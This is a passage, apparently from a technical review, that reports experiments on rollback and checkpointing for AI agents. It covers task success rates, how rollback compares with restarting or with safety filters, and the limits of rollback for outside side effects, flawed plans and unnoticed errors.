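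Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent saw only the first requirement it had not yet met. A run failed if the same requirement came back unmet five times in a row. When agents could only continue from their current state, seven models completed between 28.0 and 73.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7 per cent.

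The researchers compared rollback with three alternatives on both of these models: continuing from the current state, restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, and continuing with a safety model that could reject commands. Rollback achieved the highest final success rate and the most progress through the requirements with both models. Continuing from the current state levelled off first, and rollback kept improving after all three alternatives had levelled off.

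Starting again also undoes damage and keeps notes, so its lower success rate suggests that agents benefit from keeping the sound part of a run. The safety model, which resembles the filters in Du and Chan's survey, made GPT-5.4 perform markedly worse and left GPT-5.4 mini's performance about the same. Blocking actions that look dangerous can evidently also block useful work, and it does not prevent errors that look safe.

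The measured benefit applies to damage within the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues' system cannot undo a network request or a change to an outside service. It restores the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so rewinding does not by itself repeat a payment made before the checkpoint. But if the agent paid after the checkpoint, rewinding does not reverse the payment, and the agent may pay again as it continues. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite work showing that current rollback systems can repeat payments in this way.

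Even when everything can be undone, an agent that returns to an earlier state may make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined records of 95 failed runs, without rerunning them, and judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the agents would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. The notes *AgentRewind* gives the agent about what has already failed might help with a bad plan, but they cannot correct a task description that was wrong from the start.

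Rollback also depends on noticing the error. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, an automatic checker reported an unmet requirement after every failed submission. Agents in ordinary use may have to notice problems themselves. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those.
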